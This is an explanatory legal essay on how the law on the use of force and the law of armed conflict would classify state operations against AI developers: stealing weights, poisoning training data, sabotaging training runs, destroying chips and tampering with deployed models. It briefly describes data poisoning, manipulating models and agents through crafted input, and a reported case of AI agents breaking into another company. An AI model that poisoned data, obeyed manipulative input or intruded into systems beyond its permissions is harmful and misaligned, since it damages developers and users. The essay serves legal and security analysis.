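# Attacks on AI developers, data centres and models: how the law on war and the use of force classifies them

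## What does the law classify, and what can be attacked in an AI system?

International law sorts hostile acts between states into categories, and the category affects how the victim may lawfully respond. The same operation might count as ordinary spying, as a breach that the victim may answer only without force, or as the start of a war. Governments and lawyers shaped most of the categories with spies, armies and bombs in mind, and since the late 1990s they have had to fit operations through computer networks into them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make classification harder still, because what a hostile state might want to take from them or deprive them of includes buildings full of machines, files, and ideas in employees' heads.

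How the law on the use of force applies to cyber operations became an urgent question in 2007, when hostile operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a member of NATO. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of what states have since said on the matter, reports that government legal advisers had no ready answers on whether Russia had used force or whether NATO could respond in self-defence. It is now fairly well settled that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations. UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on this in 2013, 2015 and 2021, although *Cyber operations and international law* (Ayesha Malik, 2025), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, records Russia and Nicaragua as dissenters who saw a legal vacuum until states wrote a binding treaty. How the Charter applies is much less settled, and only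 states can settle it. Their published positions therefore carry more weight than any scholar's opinion, including the Tallinn Manual, which an international group of experts wrote for NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) and from which many states borrow.

### Two bodies of law

The law on the use of force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs when a state may resort to force. Its core is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, under which members must "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force" against other states. A state may use force in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs", or when the Security Council authorises it. Force used with the affected state's consent does not breach the rule either.

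The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. According to *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, an explainer by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this is partly for a practical reason. Each side would claim to be the victim of aggression, so nobody would apply rules that depended on who was right. The rules also exist to protect people caught up in war, and people on the aggressor's side need that protection too.

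The same act can therefore be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under the other. A state that bombs a rival's data centre in an unprovoked war breaks the law on the use of force, whatever the building contained. Whether it also breaks the law of armed conflict depends on how the building served the enemy's forces and how much harm to civilians the commanders should have expected. The law on the use of force allows the attacked state to fire back in self-defence, but its pilots can still commit war crimes.

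### The lines an operation can cross

The lowest legal threshold an attack can cross is a violation of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. An operation with severe destructive effects clearly violates sovereignty. For subtler intrusions, CCDCOE's *Scenario 20*, a worked example in an online legal handbook, shows that states have not agreed on the criteria or the threshold. A state that can show a violation may respond with retorsion (unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats) or countermeasures (non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to make the wrongdoer stop).

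The next category is prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. An operation must both be coercive and concern such matters. Stealing a ministry's files is not coercion, however damaging the theft, but forcing a government to abandon a policy may be. The victim may again take countermeasures, and its legal basis is firmer than in the previous category because states generally accept that the rule covers cyber operations, although its limits remain vague.

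States identify a use of force mainly by comparing an operation's effects with those of conventional weapons. A use of force is a serious breach of the Charter, but on the prevailing view the victim may not respond with force unless the act is also an armed attack. If it is not, the victim can still resort to retorsion, countermeasures and, in extreme cases, a plea of necessity. The United States, however, holds that every unlawful use of force is also an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations.

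The International Court of Justice describes armed attacks as the "most grave forms" of the use of force. A state that suffers one may use force in self-defence, alone or with allies, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. It need not respond in kind, so if the armed attack came through its computer networks, it may respond with missiles. Poland has pointed out that an aggressor that hardly depends on computers would otherwise have little to fear.

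Whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact about the fighting between the parties, not the highest level on this scale of gravity. The answer determines whether the law of armed conflict applies. Once that law applies, each side's forces may strike the enemy's fighters and military objectives, meaning objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.

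The law of armed conflict gives "attack" a separate meaning from "armed attack". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains that an act meeting this definition triggers the rules that require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh civilian harm against military gain, and take precautions. An attack can be as small as one soldier shooting at another in a trench. The soldier who shoots back also carries out an attack, and both may be acting lawfully. An armed attack, by contrast, has to be grave, is always a breach of the law by the state that launches it, and can happen in peacetime. The word "cyberattack", as journalists use it, matches neither term because it covers everything from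 a stolen password to a wrecked power station.

Attribution is the legal finding that an act counts as a particular state's act, usually because the state's organs carried it out or others did so on its instructions or under its direction or control. Article 2(4) binds only states, so an intrusion that nobody can attribute to a state does not breach it, however much damage it does.

### The parts of an AI project

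A modern AI model is built from computing power, data and algorithms. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips to gradually adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both stages depend on people and buildings as well as software, so there are six different things a hostile state could target.

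| Target | Typical hostile act | Visible? | Reversible? | Physical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poison | Rarely, until the model misbehaves | Yes, if someone finds the fault and retrains | No |
| Training run | Disrupt | A stoppage is; quiet corruption is not | Mostly, at a cost in time and computing | Usually not |
| Weights | Steal | Often not | No | No |
| Chips and buildings | Destroy | Yes | Only by replacing and rebuilding | Yes |
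| Deployed model | Manipulate | Sometimes, in its output | Usually | Only if the model controls equipment |
| Staff | Recruit or kill | A killing is; recruitment is not | No | Only a killing |

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen discuss it as a way the United States might slow China's AI development. They cite a US government commission's warning that even small manipulations of data can change how a system operates. Poisoning need not involve a break-in. Developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, according to a study on protecting model weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. A saboteur could leave poisoned text on the open web and wait for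 the developer to collect it. Rules about intrusion into another state's territory are hard to apply to such an act.

A training run ties up a large stock of chips, often for weeks or months. If an attacker halts it, engineers who keep saved copies can resume from the last good one. Altering the code or settings so that the run continues but produces a worse model would be far harder to notice. A partial precedent is the 2009 attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, where hostile code made centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds while the control room's computers showed that everything was normal. Malik, writing in Dawn, puts the loss at over 1,000 centrifuges and a year's delay. A corrupted training run could also delay a developer by months, but without damaging any chips.

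Weights are the most obvious thing to steal because they concentrate the computing, data and research that went into a model. RAND found that, to run a model, a thief needs only the weights, enough computing for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions. Theft leaves the original in place, so the developer loses exclusivity and may not notice for some time, and no one can recall the copies. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

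Attacks on chips and buildings cause physical damage, as the strikes on data centres in the Gulf and in Russia did. Bombing a data centre removes computing power and may kill the people inside, but it does not necessarily destroy the model. A file of weights can be stored in several places at once, so a developer with a copy elsewhere can carry on once it finds other chips. Physical destruction can therefore be the gravest act in law even though it is a fairly ineffective way to eliminate a finished model.

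A deployed model has to accept input from outside, so an adversary can send it carefully written text that may induce it to disclose information or run harmful code. The risk is greater with AI agents, which are models that have tools and pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one, because whoever manipulates an agent also gains some use of its tools. Agents can also carry out intrusions themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

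An AI developer's staff know things that its files don't fully record. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 routes by which an adversary might obtain them, including bribery, extortion, seduction, planted job candidates, armed break-in and military takeover. The 20 experts consulted for the study worried most about employees, both those who let something slip in conversation or at a conference and those whom someone has deliberately recruited. An important idea may fit into a few sentences. It may also be worth more than any single model, because stolen weights give the thief one working system, while a stolen training method can improve every system the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.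 Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Killing a researcher, unlike stealing an idea, deprives the project of what that person knew without giving it to anyone else, though colleagues may know much of it anyway.

The armed break-in on that list shows the difference between an operation's means and its result. Soldiers who storm a laboratory to copy its weights give the sponsoring state the same advantage as a hacker who copies them over a network, but only the soldiers physically break in.

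That difference matters because states classify operations by their consequences, and they agree only on physical ones. The American formulation, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote, compares the damage from a cyber operation with the damage that "dropping a bomb or firing a missile would" cause. Some governments go further. Norway, for example, accepts that widespread economic harm from digital sabotage may amount to a use of force. But the Dutch government has cautioned that there is no consensus on treating an operation as an armed attack if it causes no deaths or physical damage, however serious its other consequences. States also disagree about what counts as an attack within an armed conflict. Israel and Denmark require physical harm, while France and Germany do not, though Germany excludes the mere copying of data, as CCDCOE records.

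Much of the value of an AI project lies in information, which an adversary can copy or corrupt without physically damaging anything. A fire in a data centre full of replaceable chips fits easily into the existing legal categories. Copying the model weights from those chips may give a rival everything the data centre was built to produce, yet it causes almost no damage under the tests that states agree on.

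## Are sabotage, espionage and subversion legal categories?

People usually call a break-in at an AI company spying or sabotage, rather than a violation of sovereignty or a use of force. In wartime, those words have legal consequences, mostly for individuals captured by the enemy. In peacetime, international law has no general rule against spying or sabotage. "Subversion" has a narrower meaning in the UN texts that mention it than in everyday use.

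### Rid's case against "cyber war"

The political scientist Thomas Rid gave the best-known argument for classifying cyber operations as sabotage, espionage or subversion in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He drew on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to define an act of war as an act of force that is potentially lethal, instrumental and political. "Instrumental" means that one side uses violence, or the threat of it, to make the other do something. Rid examined the known cyber operations individually and found none that met this definition on its own.

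He argued that they were all sophisticated versions of activities "as old as warfare itself". Sabotage, in his sense, is a deliberate attempt to weaken or destroy an economic or military system, and mainly targets things. Espionage means getting into a system to extract protected information. Subversion means undermining an established authority by influencing people's loyalties.

Rid's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that wars will extend into computer networks, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in his 2013 review of the later book version. Russia disabled Viasat satellite modems in February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine. This doesn't refute Rid, because it was sabotage in support of a war that Russia fought mainly with tanks and missiles.

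The main objection, which John Stone, a scholar of war at King's College London, made in 2013, is that war requires force but the force need not kill anyone. Flattening an empty factory with bombs is surely an act of war, and wrecking its machines with code might be one too. This matters for AI developers because most ways of ruining their work would kill nobody.

The instrumental criterion is also open to doubt. IEEE's review of *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* notes that, under this criterion, the victim has to know who is responsible, or it can't know whose demands to meet. That is true of coercion, but some adversaries only want the damage. Whoever sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz gained a delay whether or not Iran could name the culprit. A state that secretly spoiled a rival's training run would also get what it wanted without demanding anything. Rid could answer that this is why such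 an operation is sabotage and not war, but that dispute is largely about vocabulary. The UN Charter doesn't use Rid's terms, and Article 2(4) applies whether or not anyone would call the result a war.

### Spies and saboteurs in wartime

Wartime espionage is an unusual legal category because the law permits the activity but lets the enemy punish the spy. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which the ICRC indexes under "espionage permissible", allows armies to gather information about the enemy. Under Article 29, a spy is someone who does so secretly or under false pretences in a belligerent's zone of operations, intending to pass the information to the other side. Article 30 requires a trial before any punishment. Under Article 31, a spy who rejoins his own army and is captured later is a prisoner of war and may not be punished for the earlier spying.

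Article 46 of Additional Protocol I keeps most of this scheme for members of the armed forces. Those the enemy catches spying have no right to prisoner-of-war status, but soldiers who gather information in their own uniform are not spies. The article covers any territory the enemy controls, which is a wider area than the zone of operations.

Both definitions depend on where the person is. An intelligence officer in their own country who copies a model's weights over a network is not a spy in this sense, and the Tallinn Manual interprets the rule the same way. An army officer who joins the enemy's AI company under a false name and leaves with the weights on a drive would be a spy.

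Saboteurs are harder to classify because no treaty on the law of armed conflict defines sabotage. The word does appear in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in enemy hands. Its drafters had reason to be wary of such labels, because during the Second World War authorities had punished people for "intelligence with the enemy" when they had only listened to a foreign broadcast or tried to cross a border.

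Article 5 of the Convention was a compromise between delegations that wanted to exclude irregular fighters and others that wanted to protect them. In occupied territory, a person detained by the occupier as a "spy or saboteur" may lose the right to communicate with the outside world, but only where "absolute military security so requires". The detainee keeps the right to humane treatment and a fair trial. Under Article 68, an occupier may impose the death penalty on a protected civilian only for espionage, serious sabotage of its military installations, or intentional offences that caused death, and only if the territory's law punished such offences with death before the occupation.

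Article 68 would clearly cover someone who wrecked a server room inside the occupying army's headquarters. If the army rented computing power from a commercial data centre, a court would first have to decide whether the building was one of the occupier's military installations.

A soldier who blows up an enemy depot in uniform is an ordinary combatant, so these rules are not needed in his case. If the enemy captures him, he is a prisoner of war and cannot be prosecuted for a lawful act of war. If he wears civilian clothes, he risks losing prisoner-of-war status, and his captors may then try him for the explosion as a crime.

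In June 1942, German submarines landed eight men on beaches in New York and Florida with explosives and orders to wreck American war industry. The men buried their uniforms after landing. A military commission sentenced all eight to death, and the United States executed six of them that August. The Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority in *Ex parte Quirin*, reasoning that unlawful combatants may stand trial "for acts which render their belligerency unlawful". The American lawyer Richard Baxter, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in 1951 that such people break no international rule by fighting out of uniform. In his view, they lose the protection given to lawful combatants, so the captor is free to apply its own criminal law.

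Zwanenburg's *Are "Unprivileged Belligerents" Protected by the Civilians Convention and, If So, How?* (2025) rejects some lawyers' argument that saboteurs of this kind fall outside the Fourth Geneva Convention altogether. *Quirin* is older than the Convention and played no known part in its drafting. Article 5 also limits such saboteurs' rights, which would be pointless if they had none. Under the German military manual, they are protected persons if they meet the nationality criteria, and Israel's Supreme Court declined to recognise a third class between civilian and combatant.

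Zwanenburg concedes that location matters. Most of the Convention's protections apply in occupied territory and to foreigners in enemy territory, but not to someone the enemy captures in an unoccupied part of his own country. They would normally cover a foreign agent caught planting a device in a data centre in enemy territory, subject to Article 5.

### Sabotage and subversion in peacetime

On 30 July 1916, while the United States was still neutral, German agents blew up Black Tom, a depot in New York harbour full of munitions for Germany's enemies. The bombing was part of a longer German campaign to stem the flow of war supplies to the Allies, according to the Lieber Institute post by Corn and Jensen. The United States entered the war only in April 1917, chiefly over submarine warfare. In 1930, a German-American claims commission rejected the American claims over the bombing for lack of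 proof. It held Germany responsible only in 1939.

Today, a state whose agents blew up a neutral country's munitions depot would almost certainly be using force in breach of the Charter, whether or not anyone called the bombing sabotage.

Sabotage has no general definition in peacetime international law either, although some treaties make particular acts crimes, such as destroying an airliner in service. Corn and Jensen conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful as such, and they compare it to espionage in this respect. Sabotage can still breach other rules. It covers everything from a bombing to a few altered files, so its legality depends on what the saboteur did and which of those rules apply. National criminal law often does define sabotage, so a saboteur may go to prison for an act that breaches no international obligation of the government that sent him.

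Corn and Jensen take the argument furthest in *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), the longer chapter on which the post is based. They maintain that carefully designed tools might "poison China's progress in AI" without crossing any threshold in international law. The argument seems strongest on the use of force, since altering data need not break anything. It is weaker on sovereignty, where states have yet to agree on a threshold. If the argument is sound, China could also use it to justify corrupting American data.

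Past practice is also weaker support than it looks. Corn and Jensen point to a long record of covert peacetime sabotage, including faulty software that the United States supposedly slipped to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, supposedly leading to a pipeline disaster. That story comes largely from the 2004 memoir of a former American official, and others have disputed it. Even well-documented cases are limited evidence of what the law allows when the operations were secret, because a government that denies an operation isn't claiming a right to carry it out.

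Subversion, unlike sabotage, appears in UN texts on peacetime conduct. The General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration forbids states to organise, assist, finance, incite or tolerate "subversive, terrorist or armed activities directed towards the violent overthrow of the regime" of another state. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated support for "subversive or terrorist armed activities" in another state as an indirect form of intervention by force. The United States had helped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court found that arming and training them amounted to a threat or use of force. Merely sending them money was not a use of force, but it was still a prohibited intervention.

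Both texts link subversion with violence. Rid uses the word for any deliberate effort to erode an authority, including by peaceful agitation. A 1981 General Assembly declaration came closer to his usage by calling on states to abstain from hostile propaganda intended to interfere in one another's affairs. Western states voted against it, which makes it weak evidence of a rule that binds them.

### Access whose purpose nobody can see

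Suppose that intruders steal the password of an engineer who runs a training cluster, the linked machines on which a developer trains a model. With that password, they could copy the model's saved weights, corrupt the model by editing the code that feeds it data, or stop the training run.

The early steps would look much alike whether the intruders came to steal or to sabotage. They would list files, read settings and find the backups. Even a large transfer of weights out of the building wouldn't prove that they had come only to steal, since a careful saboteur might want a copy to test whether a planned corruption would pass the developer's checks. The intruders may not have decided either, because an intelligence service can acquire access first and let its government choose, perhaps years later, how to use it.

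This already happens with other infrastructure. In May 2023, Microsoft publicly described a hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon, which the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The intruders mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, which made them hard to distinguish from staff.

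The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They inferred this largely from the group's choice of targets, because a water utility holds little secret information that would justify five years of spying. China denied responsibility. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took the remarks as an admission. The conclusion that the group was preparing for disruption is still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

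The same reasoning would fail at an AI company. An intruder could have good reason either to steal its weights or to ruin its training runs, so we can infer almost nothing about the intruder's purpose from the choice of target.

The law deals with part of this problem by looking at effects. An intruder who has only read files so far has caused no damage comparable to a bomb's, so the victim could not treat the intrusion as an armed attack merely because the same access might later allow something worse. The victim still needs no legal justification to lock the intruder out of its own machines. The FBI did something similar in December 2023, when it obtained a court's permission to delete malware from hundreds of routers in the United States that Volt Typhoon was using to hide its traffic.

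Purpose does matter for prohibited intervention. Corn and Jensen argue that when a state corrupts another state's data, the legal question is what outcome it intended, so a victim that can't show that purpose may struggle to prove coercion.

### Changing what a model tells people

An intruder might also leave the model running and alter its output. In May 2025, replies from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the questions were unrelated. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. It did not accuse a foreign state, but a hostile intelligence service with the same access could have made a similar but less conspicuous change.

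Under Rid's definitions, such an operation could be both sabotage and subversion. Tampering with a company's product is sabotage, and doing so to turn a population against its government is subversion. Sabotage would be the better word if the model merely became useless, and subversion would be better if its answers remained fluent and helpful but persuaded users that their courts were corrupt. In that case, the company might not notice that anything was wrong.

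Neither word settles the legal question. A model's slanted answers would count as subversion in the UN texts' sense only if they served a violent overthrow, for instance by helping insurgents organise. Otherwise the victim state would have to show coercion, and states disagree about whether lies that persuade people can coerce a government. The victim state would have a better case if the model gave voters the wrong polling date, because that could stop them from voting.

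## When does an operation against an AI developer count as a use of force or an armed attack?

When a foreign intelligence service sabotages an AI developer's training run, the developer's government has to decide whether the other state used force in breach of the UN Charter and, if so, whether that force was grave enough to be an armed attack. Lawyers approach both questions with the scale-and-effects test, assessing how much harm the operation did and what kind.

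### The scale-and-effects test

The test for an armed attack comes from *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for the contras. The Court held that a state's sending of armed bands across a border is an armed attack only if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" would not qualify, but the Court did not say how many deaths or how much damage separates an armed attack from a frontier incident.

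International lawyers later applied the test to cyber operations and to the lower threshold of force. *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) argues that the Court's focus on scale and effects is equally useful for identifying force, since every armed attack is also a use of force. It defines a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), keeps these rules under new numbers. Rule 68 repeats the Charter's ban on force, Rule 69 defines force, and Rule 71 applies the test to armed attacks.

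Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that objects to the "scale and effects" test, and NATO has written it into its doctrine for cyber operations. States agree less on what "scale" and "effects" mean. The African Union's 55 members count an operation's duration, targets and weapons as its scale, and the extent of the damage as its effects. Australia defines scale as how serious or extensive the harm is, and effects as the kind of harm. An intruder who quietly corrupted a training run for three months would have acted on a fairly large scale under the African Union's definition, because of the duration, but perhaps not under Australia's.

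A cyber operation is easy to compare with a conventional attack when it causes damage that a bomb could have caused. American officials give the examples of a nuclear meltdown, a dam opened above a town, and planes that crash because air traffic control has failed. The comparison is much harder for some operations against AI developers, such as one that makes a model slightly worse at reasoning, because no conventional weapon has that effect.

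An operation can also be a use of force without directly damaging anything, as the Court's finding on arming and training the contras shows. The Tallinn experts concluded that a state uses force if it gives a group malicious software and trains it to use that software in cyberattacks on another state. A government that equipped and trained hackers to wreck a rival's data centres could therefore breach Article 2(4) even if its own officers never accessed the rival's networks.

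### The Tallinn factors

For less clear cases, the experts listed eight factors that they expected to influence whether governments treat an operation as a use of force, but stressed that these were not legal criteria. The most important is severity. An operation that physically harms people or property is a use of force unless the harm is trivial, and one that causes only inconvenience never is. Between these extremes, an operation is more likely to count the more it affects critical national interests.

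Governments are more inclined to regard an operation as force when its harm is immediate (it comes quickly), direct (few steps separate it from the operation) and measurable (they can put figures on it). Silent sabotage of a training run meets all three criteria weakly. The developer may notice nothing for weeks. Its commercial losses depend on what customers would have paid for the finished model, and nobody can say exactly how good that model would have been. Stealth therefore makes the operation look less like force, as well as making it harder to trace.

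Invasiveness is the degree to which intruders penetrate systems that the victim wants to protect. Breaking into a well-guarded training cluster would be highly invasive. Most computer espionage is also highly invasive, but the experts did not regard it as force because international law does not prohibit spying as such. They called this consideration presumptive legality, meaning that governments are less likely to regard an act as force if the law generally allows acts of that kind.

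The remaining factors are state involvement and military character. An operation looks more like force if a state's own organs carried it out, and more so if armed forces carried it out or were its target. An attack on a developer that trains models for its country's military would therefore look more like force than an attack on one that sells a chatbot. The experts said governments might also consider the political climate, the attacker's record, and whether the target was critical infrastructure.

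Denmark's published position repeats the eight factors almost word for word, but other states have drawn up their own lists. France considers who instigated the operation, how far the intruders got into the system, what effects they achieved or intended, and what they targeted. The United States includes the actor's intent, and NATO's doctrine includes how reversible the effects are. None of these lists assigns weights to its factors, so two governments could apply the same factors to the same intrusion in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

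### Physical damage, lost function and economic harm

Beyond serious physical harm, states' published positions diverge, as Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, an online collection of them, shows.

Some states refer only to physical harm. Israel speaks of operations "expected to cause physical damage, injury, or death", and the United States of "death, injury, or significant destruction". Finland says that a cyber operation must have caused "death, injury or substantial material damage" to justify self-defence. These governments may later accept a broader view. Israel adds that there may be room to examine operations without physical damage, and Finland says that the question of economic harm "merits further consideration".

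Other states say that loss of function, where a system stops working although nothing is broken, can also be a use of force. Ireland's example is "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure". Norway refers to "severe disruption to the functioning of the State", such as ransomware in the power grid or telecommunications. Singapore says that a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure could even be an armed attack, which is a higher threshold. Italy calls including loss of function "controversial", but thinks it could be justified because societies now rely heavily on computers.

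A few governments allow that an operation causing severe economic harm could be a use of force. The Netherlands says it "cannot be ruled out" that an operation with "a very serious financial or economic impact" would qualify. Denmark gives the example of a malfunctioning financial system that causes significant economic damage, and Norway refers to "widespread economic effects and destabilisation". France goes furthest and would accept "considerable physical or economic damage" as grounds for calling a cyber operation an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that says so unambiguously, although officials in several countries have privately expressed the same concern.

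The main argument against counting economic harm is that states have twice refused to include economic coercion in the ban on force. They rejected a proposal to do so at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where they drafted the UN Charter, and rejected the idea again while negotiating the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. Sanctions are therefore not force, however much they cost. A supporter of the broad view could reply that refusing to trade with a bank is different from breaking into its computers and disabling them, even if the bank loses the same amount. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether a cyber operation that crashes a major stock exchange would be an armed attack. Some doubted that financial loss alone could be the kind of damage an armed attack requires, while others thought the catastrophic consequences were enough.

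Opinion seems to be moving towards the broad view. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states accept that non-physical harm can count as a use of force, and argues that altering or deleting data can also qualify. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of a CCDCOE paper, says that 17 of the 32 allies had published their own positions by early 2026 and that many allies would take severe non-physical harm into account. But governments have yet to act on these statements. As of 2022, according to Cyber Law Toolkit, no state that had suffered a non-destructive operation against its critical infrastructure had called it a use of force.

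Even the broad positions may offer an AI developer little protection, because they mostly concern services that a whole country depends on, and nobody yet depends on a model that is still being trained. The case for protection would be stronger if an operation shut down the computers running a finished model that hospitals and power companies relied on. Private ownership would not necessarily weaken that case; Iran, for one, says that the ban on force protects vital infrastructure "whether owned by the public or private sector".

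A developer's military work might matter more. France says that "penetrating military systems in order to compromise French defence capabilities" could be a use of force even without physical damage. Poland lists deactivating a missile defence system alongside wrecking a power plant as operations that may count as a use of force. Either government could apply this reasoning to a laboratory whose models help run its defences.

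### From force to armed attack

Most states, unlike the United States, reserve self-defence for the gravest uses of force. The American statement of 2021 refers to a "use of force / armed attack", joining the two terms with a slash. Any response must still be necessary and proportionate, so a minor use of force would not justify a major war under the American view either.

The American view has practical appeal. If some uses of force are not armed attacks, a state can suffer limited force and have no right to use force in return, which might encourage an aggressor to stay just below the threshold. Finland defends the distinction by arguing that the Charter exists to prevent escalation. If every use of force permitted a forcible reply, small incidents could more easily become wars.

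The gap between a use of force and an armed attack may be narrow for operations that cause physical harm. The experts in the 2013 manual agreed that any use of force that kills or injures people, or damages or destroys property, would be an armed attack. But elsewhere in their commentary they say that the harm has to be "significant", and they accepted that the law does not set an exact threshold. Schmitt notes that many commentators would exclude only inconsequential incidents, and that the Court has since indicated that an attack on one military installation might be enough. France, by contrast, says that force is not an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible.

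A victim state may be able to treat a series of smaller operations as a single armed attack. The experts would allow this if the operations are related, come from the same originator or from several acting together, and jointly have the required scale and effects. France and Singapore take the same view. NATO declared at its 2023 Vilnius summit that a "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could amount to an armed attack.

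Suppose that a state's hackers enter a developer's data centres once a month and burn out 500 chips each time. One such incident might be too small to be an armed attack, but after a year the developer has lost 6,000 chips to what is plainly a single campaign. If the hackers copied a set of weights each month instead, a state that requires physical damage for an armed attack would have no damage to add up, even after twelve thefts.

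Adding incidents together also makes the case harder to prove, because the victim state must link each one to the same originator or group. The response must still be necessary, and a government would struggle to justify a missile strike if the developer could end the campaign by fixing a vulnerability in its network.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the code that destroyed centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the best test of these thresholds. Dawn attributes it to the United States and Israel. The Tallinn experts considered it one of the clearest cases of a cyber operation that amounts to a use of force. Some of them thought it was also an armed attack, unless those responsible could justify it as self-defence against an imminent Iranian armed attack.

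Governments have been much more reserved. Brazil said in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, no state had yet claimed that a cyber operation breached the ban on force. If so, Iran had not made that claim either, even though Stuxnet had destroyed its equipment. According to Dawn, Iran later launched its own cyber operations against American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco, erasing data on tens of thousands of computers.

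The Tallinn factors are meant to help predict how states will classify an operation, but states chose not to classify Stuxnet, one of the clearest cases. Iran may still have thought it was unlawful. A government may stay silent because it doesn't want to reveal how badly it has suffered, or because it fears that people will demand retaliation if it calls the operation a use of force. Other governments may want to keep the option of carrying out similar operations. The Tallinn Manual is therefore a better guide to the legal arguments available to a victim state than to what its government will say in public.

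Stuxnet also shows how much the legal classification depends on physical damage. Its creators presumably cared more about delaying Iran's nuclear programme than about destroying centrifuges. If the code had made the machines spin uselessly for a year without damaging them, Iran might have lost just as much time, but the experts would have had no destroyed property to cite. A corrupted training run resembles this hypothetical case because it wastes time without damaging equipment.

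### One intrusion with four possible outcomes

Suppose that State A's intelligence service enters the training cluster of a private laboratory in State B, and that State B can prove it. State B's economy produces 1 trillion dollars a year. The intruders then do one of four things:

- (a) They copy the weights of the laboratory's best model.
- (b) They silently corrupt a three-month training run that cost 100 million dollars, so that the resulting model is useless.
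- (c) They make 20,000 chips permanently unusable. These are the laboratory's oldest chips, worth 4,000 dollars each, so the loss is 80 million dollars.
- (d) They disable the cooling and the automatic shutdown, which causes a fire that kills two technicians.

On the strict view, only physical damage, injury or death can make the operation a use of force. On the broad view, loss of function or severe economic harm can too.

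| Outcome | Use of force on the strict view? | Use of force on the broad view? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Weights copied | No | No | No |
| (b) Training run ruined | No | Arguable, but probably not | Almost certainly not |
| (c) Chips unusable | Yes if the hardware is damaged; otherwise disputed | Probably | Disputed |
| (d) Fatal fire | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Copying the weights is the simplest case because nothing in State B breaks or stops working, though it may be the most valuable outcome for State A. The Tallinn experts agreed that cyber theft and intelligence gathering are not armed attacks, and they did not consider espionage a use of force either. France's remark about penetrating military systems is the closest to an exception, but it would apply only if the theft compromised State B's defences.

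The method of theft could still affect whether it counts as a use of force. The experts noted that a military aircraft entering another state's airspace to spy on its networks can sometimes be a use of force, although the spying itself is not. If soldiers shot their way into the laboratory to copy the same file, State A would have used force.

Under the strict view, the ruined training run does not qualify, because the chips kept working and only performed the wrong calculations. Under the broad view, State B could cite Buchan's argument that altering data may be enough. However, no public service has failed, and 100 million dollars is only 0.01% of State B's annual output, which is hardly the "widespread" harm that Norway describes. State B would have a better argument if State A had ruined the training runs of every large developer in the country, or if this model was meant for the armed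 forces.

Whether the loss of the chips counts as physical damage depends on how State A disabled them. If its code changed the power settings and burnt out the circuits, it physically destroyed property, much as at Natanz. If the code locked the chips' firmware, the built-in software they need to start, the silicon may be intact, and a government that defines damage strictly could deny that there was any. That argument would be rather artificial, since the laboratory has to throw the chips away in either case.

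It is harder to call the loss of the chips an armed attack. The United States would do so if it considered the destruction significant enough to be a use of force. Under the majority view, State B would have to show that destroying $80 million worth of old equipment, with nobody hurt, is among the gravest forms of force. The disagreement over Stuxnet suggests that lawyers would be divided.

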